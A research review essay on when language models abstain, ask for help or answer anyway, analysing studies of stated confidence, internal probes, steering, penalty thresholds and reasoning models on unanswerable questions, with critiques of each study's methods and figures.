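- **Policy.** Steering may change how often the model abstains at a given level of confidence in its best answer.

The effect of each route is the effect of steering on the intermediate step, multiplied by the effect of that step on abstention. One unit of steering shifted the confidence measure by 0.11, and a shift of 1 would change the log-odds of abstaining by −5.15, so the confidence route contributed about −0.55. The policy route contributed −0.22. The total effect was −0.82, which gives shares of 67% and 26%. A direct effect of −0.32 remained. (The three parts don't add up to the total because the logistic model isn't linear.)

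Kumaran and colleagues conclude that steering works mainly by changing confidence. But Gemma outputs the most probable option, so it abstains exactly when the abstention option is more probable than the best answer. The confidence route is measured by changes in the gap between those same two options, so it was almost certain to account for a large share of steering's effect.

Similarly, the steering direction may represent a tendency to pick the abstention option as well as doubt about the answer, because that option had an average probability of 27% on the low-margin questions and 12% on the high-margin ones. The experiment shows that a small change in the activations can control abstention, but it doesn't cleanly separate confidence from the decision to abstain.

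### Instructed thresholds

In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues gave the models an explicit threshold, T, which they varied from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. They instructed the models to silently rate the chance that their answer was right, from 0 to 100, and to give the answer if the rating was above T%. Otherwise, the models were to output "5" to ask an "oracle LLM" for advice.

All four models abstained more as T rose, but they didn't apply the threshold accurately. A model with 80% confidence should switch from answering to abstaining when T passes 80. The fitted switching points at that confidence were:

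| Model | Value of T at which a model with 80% confidence abstains half the time | Points of threshold offset by 1 point of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 80 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 76 | 1.05 |
| Qwen 80B | 67 | 1.49 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 1.80 |

DeepSeek came closest on average, but its choices were erratic. When its confidence is 80%, the fitted model predicts that it will abstain 13% of the time at T = 0 and answer 35% of the time at T = 100.

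More abstention at higher thresholds is weak evidence that a model follows the threshold, because a model that merely becomes more cautious when given a larger number would also abstain more. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a model that follows the threshold must be able to abstain, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold.

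The figures for Gemma describe its behaviour under a favourable prompt. With the prompt used for the other models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until T reached 80. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at T = 100. Thirteen of the 20 produced abstention rates above 80% at that threshold, so the response wasn't unique to one wording.

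### Other influences on the decision

Stated confidence and token probabilities each helped to predict abstention in all four models, even after the regression accounted for the other. But stated confidence predicted correctness poorly, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probabilities. A signal can therefore affect a model's decision without being much use for detecting errors, a pattern that Kumaran's commitment study later examined in more detail.

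Kumaran and colleagues also trained probes on Gemma's activations just before its first-phase answer. The probes separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59, about the same as token probabilities (0.62). The correctness information that the probes detected beyond the two confidence measures predicted abstention about as well as chance (0.51). So in this test, letting the model decide when to abstain did not give the operator access to hidden knowledge of its errors.

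After accounting for both confidence measures, a probe on Gemma's activations could still predict whether the model would abstain, with an AUROC of 0.77. Confidence is therefore only part of what determines the choice. Question difficulty, topic and the spread of probability over the four options explained almost none of this remaining predictive power, and Kumaran and colleagues don't know what the probe was detecting.

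These results come from multiple-choice factual questions that the models had to answer without reasoning first. A model that reasons can compare alternatives, check a step or detect that something is missing before it decides, and this experiment can't show whether confidence would play the same part in that decision.

### Acting alone or asking a person

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied the same kind of choice in help-seeking. They tested eight models on four sets of recorded human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher.

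Each prompt included a hint about how predictable the case was, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made its prediction, then saw it again and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used the hints to vary the accuracy the model could expect, and measured how often it escalated at each level. They fitted a straight line to the results and took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% escalation as the model's implicit threshold.

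Their escalation rule gives the cost ratio that would justify each model's threshold:

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, relative to asking, that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
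| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

According to the fitted line, a model with a threshold above 100% would escalate more than half the time even if its prediction were certain to be right. Given the same task and hint, one model can therefore act as though an error were twice as bad as asking, and another as though it were twelve times as bad.

Model size doesn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini escalated much less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano. The thresholds are approximate because they come from straight-line fits, which work badly for models whose escalation rates didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose. The differences are still too large to come from the fit alone.

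DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the accuracy hint to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated 30% of the time without the hint, for example, they took its self-estimate to be the stated accuracy that had produced 30% escalation with the hint. These self-estimates averaged between 76% and 97%, depending on the model, while actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

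GPT-5-mini's self-estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but the average hid large errors. The estimate was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. Self-estimates didn't predict the thresholds either. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate and was among the most cautious models, while GPT-5-mini was slightly underconfident in most conditions and had the lowest threshold.

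These self-estimates are indirect, since nobody asked the models how accurate they were. The method also assumes that removing the hint changes only a model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model's escalation rate barely varies with accuracy, a small change in that rate produces a large change in the estimate.

### Stating the cost of an error

An operator might hope to correct a bad threshold by telling the model what errors cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong action costs four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold. They then counted how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating:

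| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both reasoning and a statement of the costs. Stating the costs hardly helped without reasoning, and reasoning alone didn't help because Qwen escalated less even though its predictions improved. GPT-5-mini gained 11 points from the cost statement alone, perhaps because it still reasons a little at its lowest reasoning setting.

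DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju got still better results by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation before choosing whether to act or ask. For example, if the hint gives an accuracy of 91% and an error costs four times as much as asking, the expected cost of acting is 4 × 0.09 = 0.36. This is less than 1, the cost of asking, so the model should act. The trained model chose correctly in 98–100% of cases, including on film ratings, which weren't in the training data, and when the prompt described the costs in different words.

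However, the model learned to apply a threshold to a number in the prompt, not to estimate its own accuracy. When the hint was missing, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and used it in the calculation. At a cost ratio of 4, where the right choice depends on the exact figure, it chose correctly only 48–68% of the time without the hint. The training would be useful to an operator who has a good confidence signal from another source and wants the model to act on it.

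### The effect of offering a way out

Adding an abstention option can change how a model answers. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite logic problems whose conclusions were either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 points. In the worst case, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on one dataset dropped from 61.9% to 23.2%.

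The wording of the extra option hardly mattered. Models chose "Triangular" and "Cerulean" almost as often as "Unknown", and one model explained that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". But on ordinary multiple-choice questions, the extra option had little effect. It also had less effect on larger Gemma 4 models than on smaller ones.

Ling and colleagues then removed the option to abstain and repeated the questions on which the models had used it. The models got about 66% of them right, from which the paper concludes that they could answer but had learned to imitate abstention. That conclusion is too strong, because guessing alone gets 50% right on true-or-false questions. A model would score 66% if it knew about a third of the answers and guessed the rest. With a 66% chance of being right, abstaining is the better choice whenever a wrong answer loses more than about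 2 points. The models also abstained more on problems that needed more steps, as we would expect if they were genuinely uncertain.

"Unknown" is also ambiguous in logic problems, because it can mean that the premises don't settle the conclusion. When asked why they abstained, the models attributed it to the problem rather than their own ability in at least 94.6% of cases. Many of the models may therefore have been giving a wrong answer about the logic when they seemed to abstain. An operator who wants to measure doubt should use an option that can't be mistaken for an answer.

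Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often a model abstains, even when the option clearly means abstention. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested models on foggy images. In thick fog, the small model Qwen-2B abstained on 85% of the questions when the option was that the image was too unclear to decide, but on 53% when it was "I don't know". The wording made no difference for two of the other models.

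Earlier conversation can also change how often a model abstains. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave agents hints about an answer, followed by evidence that didn't settle the question. A hint presented as the agent's own confident earlier reply lowered Gemma's abstention by 31.9 points. A user who insisted on a claim raised gpt-oss's abstention by 41.3 points, although in some of the replies counted as abstentions, the agent may only have said that it couldn't confirm the claim.

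### Fabricated evidence

The opposite failure is answering a question that nobody can answer. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models whether a share or cryptocurrency would be worth more on a given future date. Each model could give a probability, call a search tool that returned nothing about the future, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counted any probability as a commitment.

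In the first experiment, the models committed on 6.5% of the questions when they were given no data, 14.8% when given two prices, and 54.0% when given a full panel of technical indicators. When the panel belonged to a different company, the rate was 3.5%, so the increase didn't come simply from having a table of numbers.

A second experiment tested whether the data had to be real. Aggarwal replaced some or all of the figures with figures for the same asset from another date, and made them consistent with one another so that the model couldn't detect the change:

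| Data shown | Commitment, all 12 models | Commitment, three Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Short panel, real | 24.5% | 1.4% |
| Full panel, real | 37.6% | 40.3% |
| Full panel, six indicators fabricated | 38.3% | 51.4% |
| Full panel, every figure fabricated | 36.8% | 40.3% |

False figures had about the same effect as real ones. Almost all of the effect came from Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Two OpenAI models and a Gemma model committed on nearly every question whichever panel they saw, and four models never committed, though one mostly produced output that Aggarwal's software couldn't read. The averages therefore describe few of the models well.

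The definition of commitment is a larger problem. In the first experiment, counting only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50% would reduce the commitment rate with the full panel from 54.0% to 7.5%. Most of the models that "committed" gave close to even odds, a reasonable way to tell a client that the outcome is unpredictable. Their forecasts were still slightly worse than saying 50% every time, with a Brier score of 0.281 against 0.250.

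Even so, the full panel changed the choice to answer far more than it changed stated confidence. Commitment rose by 48 points, while the stated probabilities' average distance from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 points. This is consistent with the panel mainly lowering the threshold for answering. An external gate that compared these probabilities with a fixed threshold would have reacted much less to the panel.

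The models could also identify inherently unpredictable questions when the prompt asked them to classify the question before acting. With the full panel, they did so 90% of the time, and they then almost never committed. This instruction reduced commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent reduced it only to 47.6%. The classification instruction had no measurable downside on answerable questions.

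Aggarwal also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 540 invented cases, mostly about things like dice, coins and timers. The fine-tuned model declined all 40 of the original market questions. But the training worked reliably only when the response format allowed reasoning. In one run of a variant of the training that used a format without reasoning, the model gave a probability for all 48 unknowable questions.

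### Using a changed answer as the signal

Small models seldom choose "I don't know", but offering it may still reveal their uncertainty. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, adding "I don't know" to the options the second time. If the model gives the same answer both times, the system returns that answer. If the answer changes, the system abstains, even if the model switched from one ordinary option to another.

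They tested this on four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and four benchmarks, without written reasoning. These are the averages per hundred questions:

| Method | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once, no abstention option | 40.3 | 0 | 40.3 |
| Ask once with "I don't know" | 38.0 | 0 | 38.0 |
| Ask the model whether its answer is correct | 32.6 | 0 | 32.6 |
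| Second Guess | 20.1 | 9.3 | 29.4 |

The "I don't know" option did little when the model's choice was final, because the models rarely picked it. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen changed only 2 of its wrong answers to "I don't know" but switched 21 to other options. Treating every change as a sign of doubt halved the number of wrong answers but also removed 9.3 right ones. That is worthwhile if the penalty for each wrong answer is more than about half a point. The benefit shrank as models became more accurate, and Qwen gained nothing on a benchmark where it already got about 85% right.

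Second Guess therefore replaces the model's decision with an external check. The check is whether two answers agree, and software controls what happens when they differ. Unlike semantic entropy, the method has no threshold for the operator to adjust. It also can't detect an error that the model repeats.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal didn't compare asking again with an added "I don't know" option to asking the same question twice or adding an irrelevant fifth option. The extra option goes in at a random position, which can move the other options, and small models are often sensitive to option order. The gain may come mostly from asking again rather than from the "I don't know" option.

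### Current models

Current models differ in how readily they abstain at least as much as the older ones did. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, 2026) tested eight models in October 2026 on 194 questions about findings in Arctic research. The models used high reasoning effort, and every question included an option to abstain. Each question had two versions, one with the correct answer among the options and one that replaced it with another wrong answer.

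OpenAI's Astra abstained on 63.0% of questions when the correct answer was available, compared with 0.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude models abstained on 36.1% to 48.5% of these questions and Gemini models on 6.0% to 6.4%. An operator who switched from Sol to Astra without changing the prompt would therefore go from a system that almost never abstains on such questions to one that usually does.

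Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 points on average. The increase was clearest for Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points), and for the other six models it could have been due to chance. A model that doesn't know the answer can't notice that it is missing, so the small increase doesn't necessarily show poor judgment. Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when the correct answer was available, which is harsh because the questions are about narrow findings from specialist papers, and a model that doesn't know those findings should abstain.

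Astra's published scores support this more generous reading. They imply that when the correct answer was available and Astra chose to answer, it was right about nine times in ten. When the correct answer was missing, it still picked a wrong option about a quarter of the time.

OpenAI's own testing points in the same direction. According to The Next Web (2026), the company reported a hallucination rate of 12.2% for Sol and 4.2% for Astra. These figures alone don't show how much of the improvement comes from abstaining and how much from knowing more. There is less evidence on help-seeking. OpenAI's product page, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model fills in routine gaps from context and "asks focused questions when the answer could change" the outcome. This is the right policy, since a question is worth asking only if the reply might change what the model does, but the description doesn't measure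 how often Astra follows it.

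## Is self-report the bottleneck?

Probes can often identify questions that a model can't answer. The model's stated confidence usually identifies them less well, and when the choice to abstain is left to the model, it often answers them anyway. One simple explanation is that the model has internal information about what it can't answer, but it answers because its self-report loses that information. This explanation can be read in two ways, which need different evidence.

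The claim that self-report is the bottleneck can be read in two ways. On the system reading, an operator's gate that receives only the model's stated confidence can't use information in the activations that this number leaves out. On the internal reading, the model's own choice to answer or abstain depends on the same process that produces its reports, so it loses the same information the reports do.

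The two readings also lead to different practical advice. If only the system reading is right, the operator should connect the gate to a better signal. If the internal reading is right, teaching a model to report its confidence accurately should also improve its decisions in ordinary conversations, where nobody asks for a report.

Taken literally, the internal reading can't explain most wrong answers, because the models never made a report before giving them. For example, nobody asked the three chatbots how confident they were before they explained what PGGB stands for. Reasoning models are a partial exception, because they may write down a doubt and then act on it. A looser version is harder to dismiss. The process that would produce a report on request may also control whether the model answers.

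### Four premises

The full argument needs four premises:

1. The model contains a usable signal that it can't answer correctly.
2. Its report loses much of that signal.
3. Its decision depends on the report, or on whatever produces the report.
4. Bypassing or repairing the report closes the gap.

The system reading can do without the third premise, but the internal reading can't.

The first premise holds for some kinds of ignorance. Activations carry a fairly good signal that a name is unfamiliar or that a question has no answer, but a much weaker one that a particular answer is wrong. Even the good signals may come partly from the wording of the question. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites work in which classifiers given only a model's input matched the results of several apparent demonstrations of introspection.

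The second premise has good evidence in small models that answer without reasoning first. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, while the entropy of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence does. The paper calls this a "readout failure", partly because Miao and Ungar found that accuracy and stated confidence have separate directions in the activations.

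*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about two small models that answer questions about degraded images. Even with the best of three prompt templates, one of the models gave a readable confidence number on only one of five trial questions. The case that self-report is the bottleneck is weaker for models that reason before reporting, because their stated confidence is sometimes a better signal than their internal ones.

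The third premise makes a prediction that researchers can check. Let S be the internal signal, R the report and D the decision. If S affects D only through R, then

P(D | R, S) = P(D | R),

so anyone who already has the report should learn nothing more about the decision from the signal. This is not what happens. Kumaran and colleagues found that token probabilities helped to predict abstention even after they had accounted for stated confidence. In Gemma 4, Kumaran's probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC about 0.12 higher than two forms of stated confidence and token probabilities managed together.

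If the written report is a rounded version of a finer internal estimate, and the decision uses the finer estimate, then the rounding affects only the report and can't be what makes the decision bad. A defender of the internal reading could argue that this is how the model works, and may well be right.

### Adequate reports and unchanged decisions

Wang and colleagues tested the last two premises in an experiment called RiskEval. They gave ten models the points scheme behind the L/(1 + L) threshold and varied the penalty L from 0 to 100. Each model had to either answer or write "ABSTAIN", and state a numerical confidence. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

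When the penalty for a wrong answer is L = 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. Yet raising the penalty from 0 to 100 hardly changed how often the models abstained. Their stated confidence also hardly changed, which is appropriate because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

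Wang and colleagues then calculated what each model would have scored if an external rule had released its answers only when its stated confidence reached L/(1 + L). To make the penalties comparable, they divided every score by 1 + L. At L = 10, a right answer is then worth 0.09 and a wrong one −0.91. These are the average scores of six of the models on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more:

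| Model | Average stated confidence | Score when the model decides | Score under the external rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

GPT-5-nano's confidence reports implied that it should abstain on nearly every question. With 51% confidence and a penalty of L = 10 for a wrong answer, answering has an expected score of 0.51 − 0.49 × 10 = −4.4 points. The model still answered most of the questions, and its choices agreed with the expected-score rule only 19% of the time. Here the reports were good enough but the policy for acting on them failed, which is the opposite of what the bottleneck argument predicts.

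The rule raised the score to −0.004 by withholding almost all of GPT-5-nano's answers, not by identifying the correct ones. Abstaining on every question would have scored higher, at 0, and none of the ten models scored above 0 on this benchmark under the rule. Stated confidence was more useful on GSM8K. At the same penalties, the rule raised GPT-5-mini's score from 0.003, when the model made its own choices about answering, to 0.022, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.019 to 0.030.

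The table also contains failures that a better policy can't fix. Qwen3-Next stated 94% confidence on average, so the rule let through many of its wrong answers. Applying the rule recovered 0.42, but the model still scored 0.37 less than it would have by never answering. Either the model had a better internal signal that its stated confidence didn't reflect, or it had no better signal.

A rule that takes the model's stated confidence at face value can also be too cautious. On GSM8K, GPT-5-nano reported 81% confidence on average, but its published calibration error implies that it got about 97% of the questions right. Averaged over all penalties, the rule lowered its score slightly, from 0.434 to 0.425. Fitting the threshold to questions with known answers could probably have avoided this.

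The design may have encouraged the models to answer. Wang and colleagues never gave the models the threshold, so the models had to work it out from the penalty. The prompt also asks for "your best answer" before the confidence, so a model that follows this order has already committed to an answer when it states its confidence.

Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that stated confidence may not be the estimate the model acts on. GPT-5-nano might report 51% while acting on a much higher internal estimate. This would explain why it keeps answering, but self-report still wouldn't be the bottleneck within the model, because the decision would bypass the report.

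### Using confidence without responding to the stakes

In the four-phase experiment, low confidence predicted abstention, and steering a model's confidence changed how often it abstained. These findings are compatible with RiskEval's, because a model can use its confidence to choose which questions to skip without skipping more of them when the penalty for errors rises.

Suppose a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 20%, whatever the penalty. Kumaran and colleagues would correctly find a strong relationship between its confidence and its abstentions. Wang and colleagues would also be correct to find no response to risk, because the model would skip the same few questions at L = 0 and L = 100.

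In the fourth phase of that experiment, the models did respond when the threshold changed, but the prompt stated it as a percentage, so they didn't have to derive it from a penalty. Abstaining was also one of five numbered options. DeepSeek-V3 abstained on 82% of the questions in the second phase, where the prompt urged caution, while the later DeepSeek-V3.2 answered most questions in RiskEval even at high penalties.

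The same contrast appears in two models whose versions did not change between studies. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments, GPT-5-nano and Llama 4 Maverick acted alone in most cases only when they could expect to be right more than 90% of the time. In RiskEval, both answered most of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam even when the penalty for a wrong answer made answering worthwhile only with at least 91% confidence. Their stated confidence averaged 51% and 77%, respectively.

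The studies differed in format as well as task. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked for the decision in a separate step after the prediction, while RiskEval collected everything in one reply. A separate decision step might be enough to make a model apply the caution it already has. Running both formats on the same questions would test this.

The models in these experiments are all older than today's leading models. The stronger models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded somewhat to the penalty, so newer models may not show the complete lack of response found in RiskEval.

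### Reasoning models that notice the problem and carry on

The literal internal reading is most likely to hold for reasoning models, because they often write down their doubts before they answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) tested five open reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems with a flaw, such as a missing number or an undefined operation. The prompt included an instruction to write "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models did so on between 17% (R1-Distill-Llama-8B) and 54% (Qwen3-14B) of the flawed problems.

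R1-Distill-Llama-8B failed to abstain in two ways. On 28% of the problems, it made up the missing information and gave an answer. One model, for instance, added a $9.99 handling charge that the problem never mentioned. On another 55%, it repeated its reasoning until it ran out of tokens, often after writing that the problem lacked information. Liu and colleagues count both as failures to abstain, but a run that never finishes doesn't give the user a false answer, and an operator could treat it as an abstention.

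To test whether the models had noticed the flaws, Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed runs at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular runs, the model correctly replied "I don't know" at one or more of these points. The researchers also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and the models often could. This is weaker evidence, because the request reveals that there is a flaw.

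They also trained a probe on the activations during reasoning. By the end of a run, it classified problems as answerable or unanswerable with an accuracy above 80% for most of the models. They then used it as a trigger. When the probe's score crossed a threshold, the software inserted a strict instruction not to guess and pushed the model to finish. For comparison, they triggered the same intervention whenever the model's own interim answer was "I don't know":

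| Model | Flawed problems: no trigger | Interim "I don't know" | Probe | Sound problems solved: no trigger | Interim "I don't know" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 53.1% | 60.9% | 61.9% | 58.1% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 41.6% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 66.8% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 67.3% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 60.2% | 61.6% |

The first three columns of figures give the share of flawed problems on which the model abstained. The interim answer is a kind of self-report, so the table compares a trigger that uses self-report with one that bypasses it. Using the self-report achieved 82% of the probe's gain in abstention for the Llama model, 72% for Qwen3-8B and 39% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. It also lost more correct answers on sound problems than the probe did in all three models. Still, in two of the three, acting on doubts the model would state if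 asked was enough to get most of the probe's gain.

The probe reduced made-up answers by less than it increased abstentions, because many of the new abstentions replaced circular runs. The share of flawed problems on which the model made up an answer fell from 28% to 16% for the Llama model, from 25% to 15% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and from 17% to 12% for Qwen3-8B.

The action that followed the trigger mattered as much as the signal. When the probe only made the Llama model finish early, without the instruction not to guess, the model abstained on 26% of the flawed problems instead of 61%. It also made up answers more often than with no intervention (33% against 28%).

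The instruction may even account for most of the improvement. The main comparisons can't rule this out because they don't include a version that inserts the instruction at random points or in every run. Kamiński and colleagues also found that a one-line instruction to abstain when unsure did better than their probes.

### Specific answers about invented people

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation needs, but assert only what they have grounds for. Someone who has heard of Allan Peiper but doesn't know where he was born can still call him a cyclist. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) call this move to a safer, vaguer statement a Gricean retreat. They tested whether language models make this move, which is an alternative to abstaining.

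The study gave Pythia models sentences to complete, such as "Allan Peiper was born in", with either a real or an invented name. These models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on The Pile, a public collection of text, so the researchers could check which names appeared in the training text. Depending on the type of fact, the median real name in the sample appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, while the median invented name never appeared more than twice.

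A probe on the activations at the name separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.9 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. Another probe, on the activations just before the completion, predicted whether the model would write something specific, like "Victoria", or general, like "a region in Australia". The models therefore contained both pieces of information needed to switch to a general completion when the name was invented, but they mostly wrote specific completions even for people who don't exist.

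A model might give a wrong specific answer instead of a correct general one only because it starts on a specific answer and then has to finish it. To rule this out, Srinivas and colleagues compared the probabilities each model assigned to a wrong specific completion and to a range of correct general ones, such as "his hometown". The larger models still assigned higher probability to the specific completions, while the smallest assigned higher probability to the general ones, perhaps because they have stored few rare names.

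Nobody asked the Pythia models about their confidence, so the signal could not have been lost in a self-report. But there was little reason to expect these models to give vaguer answers when they were less familiar with a subject. They only learned to continue text, and in ordinary text the words "was born in" usually come before the name of a place. Nothing in their training rewarded a true but vague completion over a specific guess. This is a failure of policy, because the models had no policy that connected familiarity to caution.

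### Detecting an error without predicting failure

An accurate signal can still fail to show which answers are wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) built arithmetic problems with two to four steps and put a wrong result into an earlier step of the conversation. The wrong results were off by one, ten times too large, or in the wrong unit. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, including one with extended reasoning switched on.

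A probe separated the corrupted conversations from the clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 for every model. It still scored above 0.91 on kinds of error missing from its training data, so it hadn't just learned what each kind looks like. None of the token-probability measures that Goel and colleagues report scored above 0.70.

None of this showed in the models' replies. Without extended reasoning, the models never hedged. When asked for a confidence score, they almost always gave the highest or lowest possible, and their error rates for the two were indistinguishable.

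This fits the bottleneck argument well so far, but Goel and colleagues also tested whether the probe's score predicted when the corruption would turn a correct final answer into a wrong one. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than chance. Even a perfect report of this signal would help the user spot an earlier wrong step, but it wouldn't show which final answers to withhold.

The activations may still contain information about failure. The test compared corrupted conversations only with one another, and Goel and colleagues had trained the probe to give all of them high scores. A probe trained directly on failures might predict them better. The sample was also small. The published rates imply that there were 86 problems and that each model without extended reasoning solved only 20 to 27 of them in clean conversations, so at most 20 to 27 answers per model could have changed from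 right to wrong.

Removing the error didn't help much either. When the software had the model redo the corrupted step, the probe raised an alarm on 32–39% of the conversations instead of 96–100%, but accuracy didn't improve. Most of the mistakes had other causes, since the models got only 23–31% of the problems right even without a planted error, and planting one lowered this by 4 to 8 points.

### Why 98.2% minus 45.1% is not a gap of 53 points

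The clinical study *Interpretability without actionability* reports a gap of 53 percentage points between Qwen 2.5 7B's knowledge and its actions. It calculates this gap by subtracting the share of hazards the model flagged in its replies (45.1%) from the probe's AUROC (98.2%).

The subtraction is invalid because the AUROC measures how well a score ranks hazards above other cases, while the 45.1% is the share of hazards flagged at a single threshold and ignores false alarms. A useless model that called every case a hazard would flag 100% of hazards, and the same subtraction would give a gap of −2 points.

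The published counts allow fairer comparisons between the replies and the probe. The replies caught 45.1% of the harmful cases and correctly cleared 84.4% of the harmless ones. The AUROC of a yes-or-no signal is the average of these two rates, which here is (0.451 + 0.844)/2 = 0.65, compared with 0.98 for the probe. The replies were right on 281 of the 400 cases, or 70%, and the probe was right on 96%, a gap of 26 points.

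Some of the remaining gap comes from how the study scored the replies. Software searched them for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice to a care coordinator to "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raised the share of hazards flagged from 45.1% to 72.9%. The hazards also included 21 privacy cases, which a list of phrases about ambulances and doctors is poorly suited to catch.

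The probe's score is probably too high as well. Doctors wrote half of the cases for the study, and 66% of these were hazards, compared with 6% of the other half, which were real patient messages. A classifier that only recognised which half a case came from would therefore have an AUROC of 0.83 and an accuracy of 80%, higher than the model's replies scored. The probe already reached an AUROC of 0.96 at the earliest layer, where activations mostly reflect individual words, so it may well have used wording that reveals a case's source.

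The probe was also trained on the doctors' labels of what counted as a hazard. The model had only a general instruction to look for a "clinical hazard requiring action", so part of its shortfall may come from applying a different standard for what needs action.

A gap probably remains, since the model still missed 39 of the 144 hazards under the better search. But the study can't show whether the report or the policy is at fault, because the model's reply is both its report of the hazard and its action. The distinction may not matter to an operator. The study suggests using the probe as a separate monitor that sends suspicious cases to a person, which would work in either case if the probe performs well on real messages. That is still uncertain, because the 200 real messages included only 12 hazards.

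### A worked example

An invented example shows why it matters which part fails. Suppose a model receives 100 questions. It would answer 60 correctly, and the other 40 have no answer. A probe flags 36 of the 40. The model states low confidence on 12 of those 36 and abstains on 4 of those 12.

The model answers 36 unanswerable questions. In 4 cases, the internal signal doesn't detect that the question is unanswerable. In 24, the signal detects it but the self-report doesn't reflect it, and in 8, the self-report reflects it but the policy doesn't act on it.

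There are also false alarms. Suppose the probe flags 9 of the 60 answerable questions, stated confidence is low on 3 of them, and the model abstains on 1. With one point for a right answer and a penalty of one point for a wrong one, the possible repairs give these results:

| Repair | Unanswerable questions withheld | Answerable questions withheld | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 59 − 36 = 23 |
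| Report only, if the decision doesn't depend on it | 4 | 1 | 59 − 36 = 23 |
| Report only, if the decision depends on it | 12 | 3 | 57 − 28 = 29 |
| Policy only | 12 | 3 | 57 − 28 = 29 |
| Report and policy, or a gate on the probe | 36 | 9 | 51 − 4 = 47 |

Repairing the report means that stated confidence is now low on everything the probe flags. If the model's decision doesn't depend on its report, nothing else changes. If it does, and the model still acts on one low report in three, it abstains on 12 unanswerable questions instead of 4. An experiment that improved a model's reports and then counted its abstentions could therefore test the internal reading directly. (An external gate that read the repaired report would catch all 36 in either case.)

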